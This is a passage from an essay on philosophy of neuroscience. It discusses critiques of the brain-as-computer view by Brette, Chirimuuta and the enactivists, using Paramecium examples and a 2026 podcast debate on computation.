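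Reviewers have been readier to accept Brette's criticisms than his alternative. In a *Nature* review quoted by Schweitzer Online, Alex Gomez-Marin praised *The Brain, In Theory* for challenging rigid frameworks and for refusing to treat theory as an accessory to experiments. In the *Times Literary Supplement*, Tim Crane thought the book made a strong case that there is no reason to believe the brain is literally a computer. The Chinese reviewer Wang Xie (王榭, 2026), in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"), doubts that Brette can offer a replacement. Wang argues that science has to build models with parts that one can separate and control, and that any such model will look like a machine. Brette does work with such models. *An electrophysiological and kinematic model of Paramecium, the “swimming neuron”* links the cell's electrical activity to the path it swims. But one can model a cell,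 as one can model a storm, without having to call it a computer.

### Chirimuuta: mistaking the model for the brain

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) is about the gap between models and the brain. She began her career building computational models of cells in the visual system (Cooperrider, 2026, *Why the brain is not a computer*). Such a model might treat a cell as adding up the light and dark in its patch of the image. It predicts the cell's response well for the striped patterns used in laboratories but less well for natural scenes, where the response depends on many other things.

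Chirimuuta argues that brains are too complicated and changeable to understand as they are, so scientists have to simplify. The mistake is to treat the simplified version as the brain's real nature. An earlier generation made this mistake with reflexes. The physiologist Charles Sherrington admitted in 1906 that the simple reflex was a convenient fiction, because no part of the nervous system works alone, but others treated reflexes as the units of all behaviour. She thinks the computer model could be similarly misleading. Engineers design computers so that programmers can ignore the electrons, but nobody designed brains that way, so the details a computational model leaves out may matter to how the brain thinks.

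Chirimuuta's argument is more modest than Brette's, because it lets neuroscientists go on using computational models. Computationalists can also reply to it by showing that a particular simplification captures something in the brain, as the description of the fly's steering cells as adding arrows does. A description, like a street map, can leave out a great deal and still be true of what it keeps. But the fly's case can't support the general claim that all thinking works like this, and her warning applies to that claim.

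### Bringing forth a world

Brette names the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela as an early influence. Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch founded enactivism with *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They proposed that a living system brings forth its own world through what it does, and rejected the view that the mind represents a world with fixed features.

They illustrated this with a simulated ring of cells, each either on or off, that updated themselves by a simple rule. They placed the ring among random 0s and 1s, and whenever a cell met a 0 or a 1, it took on that value. In one version, an odd number of hits in a row at the same place gave the ring a new pattern, and an even number left it as it was. The ring had in effect picked out odd sequences, though nobody had programmed it to. However, only an observer could notice the oddness, which made no difference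 to the ring. In later work Varela and Thompson relied more on the fact that living things have to maintain themselves, so some things are good or bad for them. For example, sugar is food only because there are organisms that eat it.

Most species of *Paramecium* back away from bright light. One species, *Paramecium bursaria*, carries green algae inside it that feed it when there is light. It backs away from the dark, so it stays in sunny patches that most other species avoid.

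Someone who believes in representations can accept this. The Othello network also drew a distinction that depends on the player, since it marked discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Varela, Thompson and Rosch wanted the stronger conclusion that there is no ready-made world to represent. *Paramecium* is a harder case for them, because it ignores cane sugar until the solution is strong enough to kill it. The sugar matters to the cell before the cell responds to it. Enactivists can say that by "world" they mean only what an organism responds to as significant, but then their claim doesn't rule out inner states that stand for some of those things. To rule them out, Hutto and Myin, who are also enactivists, need their separate argument about content.

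### The debate in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debated whether scientists should use the word "computation" for what brains do. The title of The Transmitter's episode, *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), presupposes that brains aren't computational machines, but the speakers' earlier work does not. Pessoa has argued that mental functions emerge from interactions across the whole brain and can't be assigned to separate parts, which makes it hard to break thinking into steps. Favela, with Machery, had suggested reforming or abandoning the concept of representation.

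Pitkow has defended computational explanations. In Middlebrooks (2025), *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains*, he said that the only things we can understand about the brain are principles, and he looked for them in algorithms that evolution has shaped under messy constraints. Someone with this view could accept all of Brette's facts about *Paramecium* and still want to know how readily a cell should change direction, since it gets nowhere if it turns too often and swims past its food if it turns too seldom.
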